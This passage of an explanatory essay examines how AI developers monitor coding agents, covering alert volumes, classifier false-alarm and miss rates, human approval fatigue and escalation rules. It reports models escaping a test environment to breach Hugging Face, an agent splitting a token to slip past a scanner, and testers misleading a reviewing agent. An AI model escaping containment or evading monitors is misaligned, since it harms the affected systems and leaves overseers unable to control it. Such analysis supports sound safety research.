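A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week. At ten minutes each, one person could examine a week's alerts in a working day. Long trajectories may take far longer to read, but even at two hours each, two or three people could keep up. The weekly number of alerts is close to the 50 transcripts a week that Pistillo and colleagues give for reviewers at Anthropic, although those reviewers read only a tiny sample of what the monitors flag. The two figures cover different traffic, and OpenAI's excludes low-severity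 alerts.

The deliberate tests were benign triggers, because the monitor correctly identified behaviour that an employee had provoked. Without them, the load on reviewers would have been even smaller.

### What employee reports say about misses

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, along with others they had not. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the miss rate, because employees report only what they notice, and the cases people notice are probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

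Suppose agents commit 100 violations, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones. Employees happen to notice and report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor has flagged every case the employees reported but missed 40% of all violations.

If employees noticed violations at random, their reports would be a fair sample, but a few reports would still leave a lot of doubt, as a small sample does in any test.

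A monitor also misses everything in the traffic it doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its main training runs, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these monitors did not run on the tests involved. When OpenAI later applied its current monitor to the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But by then OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore good evidence that the monitor would catch a similar incident, but much weaker evidence that it would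 catch an unfamiliar one.

People can also dismiss a real alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided to let the test continue. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier. The staff apparently saw what the agents were doing but not how serious it was, which a lower false alarm rate would not have changed. There is no sign that a run of false alarms had made them careless.

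OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes and passes anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI now expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

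Under the new rule, a training run stops whenever staff can't prove within half an hour that it is harmless. The Linux kernel similarly rejects any extension that its verifier cannot clear. The rule would make it harder to repeat the decision of 27 June, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive, because they can now stop harmless runs. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. OpenAI did not give a false alarm rate for the new system.

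### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Reviewing trajectories afterwards can't undo a deleted database, so coding agents also have checks that run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides in the user's place.

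Most actions don't go through the classifier. Auto mode allows the agent to read and search files without this check, and to make edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and anything that contacts another system. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

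The classifier runs the same model in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
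|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one checked action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage removes nearly 8,000 false alarms for each dangerous action it wrongly clears.

A single false alarm does little harm here, so the trade may be less favorable than it looks. When the classifier refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. Anthropic therefore counts a false alarm as a single retry. False alarms are more of a problem when they accumulate, because auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A session of harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone,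 and after about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore makes long unattended sessions possible, which is the main purpose of auto mode.

The miss rate of 17% is the most important figure and the least certain. It comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. The examples also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The employee reports at OpenAI have the same gap. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

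Figures from customers are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But all of these blocks could in principle be false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, if false alarms are independent.

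OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval. A separate agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three.

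In tests on artificial examples, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of cases where the coding agent went further than the user wanted, and 99.3% of selected attacks that used hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, and testers found ways to mislead it. To estimate false alarms, the researchers checked the agent's decisions on requests that users had approved, and found that it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% would be false alarms if users were always right, but the researchers argue in the same post that tired users approve commands they don't understand, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

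### Whether users approve without reading

By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests. That rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many of them click without reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous request and approves the rest will approve 99.9%. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which is not subject to boredom, approved 99%.

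Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they are clearly willing to refuse. The comparison with commands shows that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they ignore commands, because people may reject a plan when they want something else, while a routine command rarely gives them much to dislike.

Users' settings are better evidence that the requests have become a nuisance. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off altogether. Staff on Guam similarly restricted a warning system because of nuisance alarms, but here each user can switch off the requests alone in a few seconds.

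To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Participants knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Participants refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

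In this experiment, participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. This gives some support to the idea that attention wears out, and the research on security analysts lacked an experiment of this kind.

But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because even the fresh participants let 83% through. They may not have read the requests, or may have read them without recognising the danger. They were also working on an artificial project rather than their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most users do, and some may have decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to differences between people, since someone who approves everything quickly will get through more requests in a session.

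Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a language model judged the harm, so other differences between the sessions could account for some of the gap. Together with the experiment, the comparison still makes it hard to defend routine manual approval as the safer option for ordinary users. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review actions on important production systems.

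### When a second opinion is worth having

An agent or monitor that is unsure can pass a case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a cost rule for this, much like the one for raising an alarm. If an agent is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs *c*<sub>w</sub> and asking a person costs *c*<sub>l</sub>, the agent should ask if

*p* < 1 − *c*<sub>l</sub> / *c*<sub>w</sub>

If asking a person takes ten minutes of their time and a mistake wastes ten hours, an agent should act alone only when it is at least 98.3% sure it is right.

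This assumes that the person is always right. If the person instead catches only a share *h* of the agent's mistakes and never objects to a correct decision, asking prevents an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*hc*<sub>w</sub>, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*<sub>l</sub> / (*hc*<sub>w</sub>). If *h* is 13.6%, the share that Anthropic's participants caught, the threshold falls to about 88%. An operator with inattentive reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases or find better reviewers.

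The same reasoning applies when the second opinion comes from a stronger model. Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini consults the larger model when a cheap probe is uncertain. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide because it ignores whether the stronger model would do any better. They train a second probe to predict the *delegation value* of each case, which is

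(probability the stronger model gives to the correct answer) − (probability the first probe gives to it)

The researchers calculate this difference on examples whose correct answers they know. In use, the second probe has to estimate the difference from the monitored model's internal activity, and the system consults the stronger model only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

In one example, the first probe correctly rated a conversation about a wrist scan as low-stakes. A method based on uncertainty would have sent it to the stronger model, which wrongly rated it high-stakes. In another example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe was confident but wrong, so the uncertainty method kept its answer. The delegation probe made the better choice in both cases.

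The new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty method across four datasets when at most 35% of cases could go to the stronger model. The advantage grew to 6.6 points when the second model was weak and usually worse than the probe. The new method stopped at about 35% of cases even when it was allowed more calls, whereas the uncertainty method always uses its full quota.

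Pona and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical test that guarantees, with 90% confidence, either a limit on calls to the stronger model or a minimum accuracy. When they required 80% accuracy, 5.6% of trials fell short, compared with 43.6% when they simply picked a threshold that met the requirement on the calibration data. However, the test found no acceptable threshold in about a third of the trials. When it did find one, 45% of cases went to the stronger model, instead of 21% without the test.

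However, a guarantee of accuracy would be of little use for monitoring agents. Half of the conversations in these datasets were high-stakes, but when violations are rare, a monitor can be almost perfectly accurate without ever raising an alarm. The operator would need a guarantee on the miss rate instead, which again requires enough known violations for calibration.

### Pressure for fewer alarms

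Developers have strong reasons to reduce false alarms even if misses rise, because a false alarm annoys someone immediately, while a miss may never be noticed. OpenAI openly made this trade for a tool that reviews proposed software changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted "modestly reduced recall", meaning that the tool finds fewer of the real problems, in return for reports that developers trust. They argue that a slow or noisy defence protects nobody because people bypass it.

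Their rule is to report a possible bug only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost. If the report is correct with probability *p*, finding the bug saves *S*, checking the report costs *V*, and a false alarm does further damage *F*, the net benefit is

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

This is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm does as much damage as losing another five. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the chance that it is real is above 23%. For a bug that would waste ten hours, 2.5% is enough. The rule therefore doesn't justify a high threshold for every bug.

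Even with this emphasis on precision, developers changed their code in response to only 52.7% of the tool's comments. A developer can respond usefully without changing the code, but the tool would probably still far exceed Google's 10% limit on ignored warnings.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Its automatic checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for them to be oversensitive. Nobody has to read the alarms, so no developer gets annoyed and switches the checks off. False alarms still have a drawback, because a model may learn to write overcautious code to satisfy the checks.

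OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days. The monitor follows an agent's whole sequence of actions, because an agent can break a rule through steps that each look acceptable. In one case, an agent split a password-like token into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

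The first version was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less "without weakening the safeguards". Before restoring access to the model, the company had replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the monitor in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It did not publish false alarm or miss rates from before and after the tuning, so outsiders can't check whether interrupting people less led to more misses.
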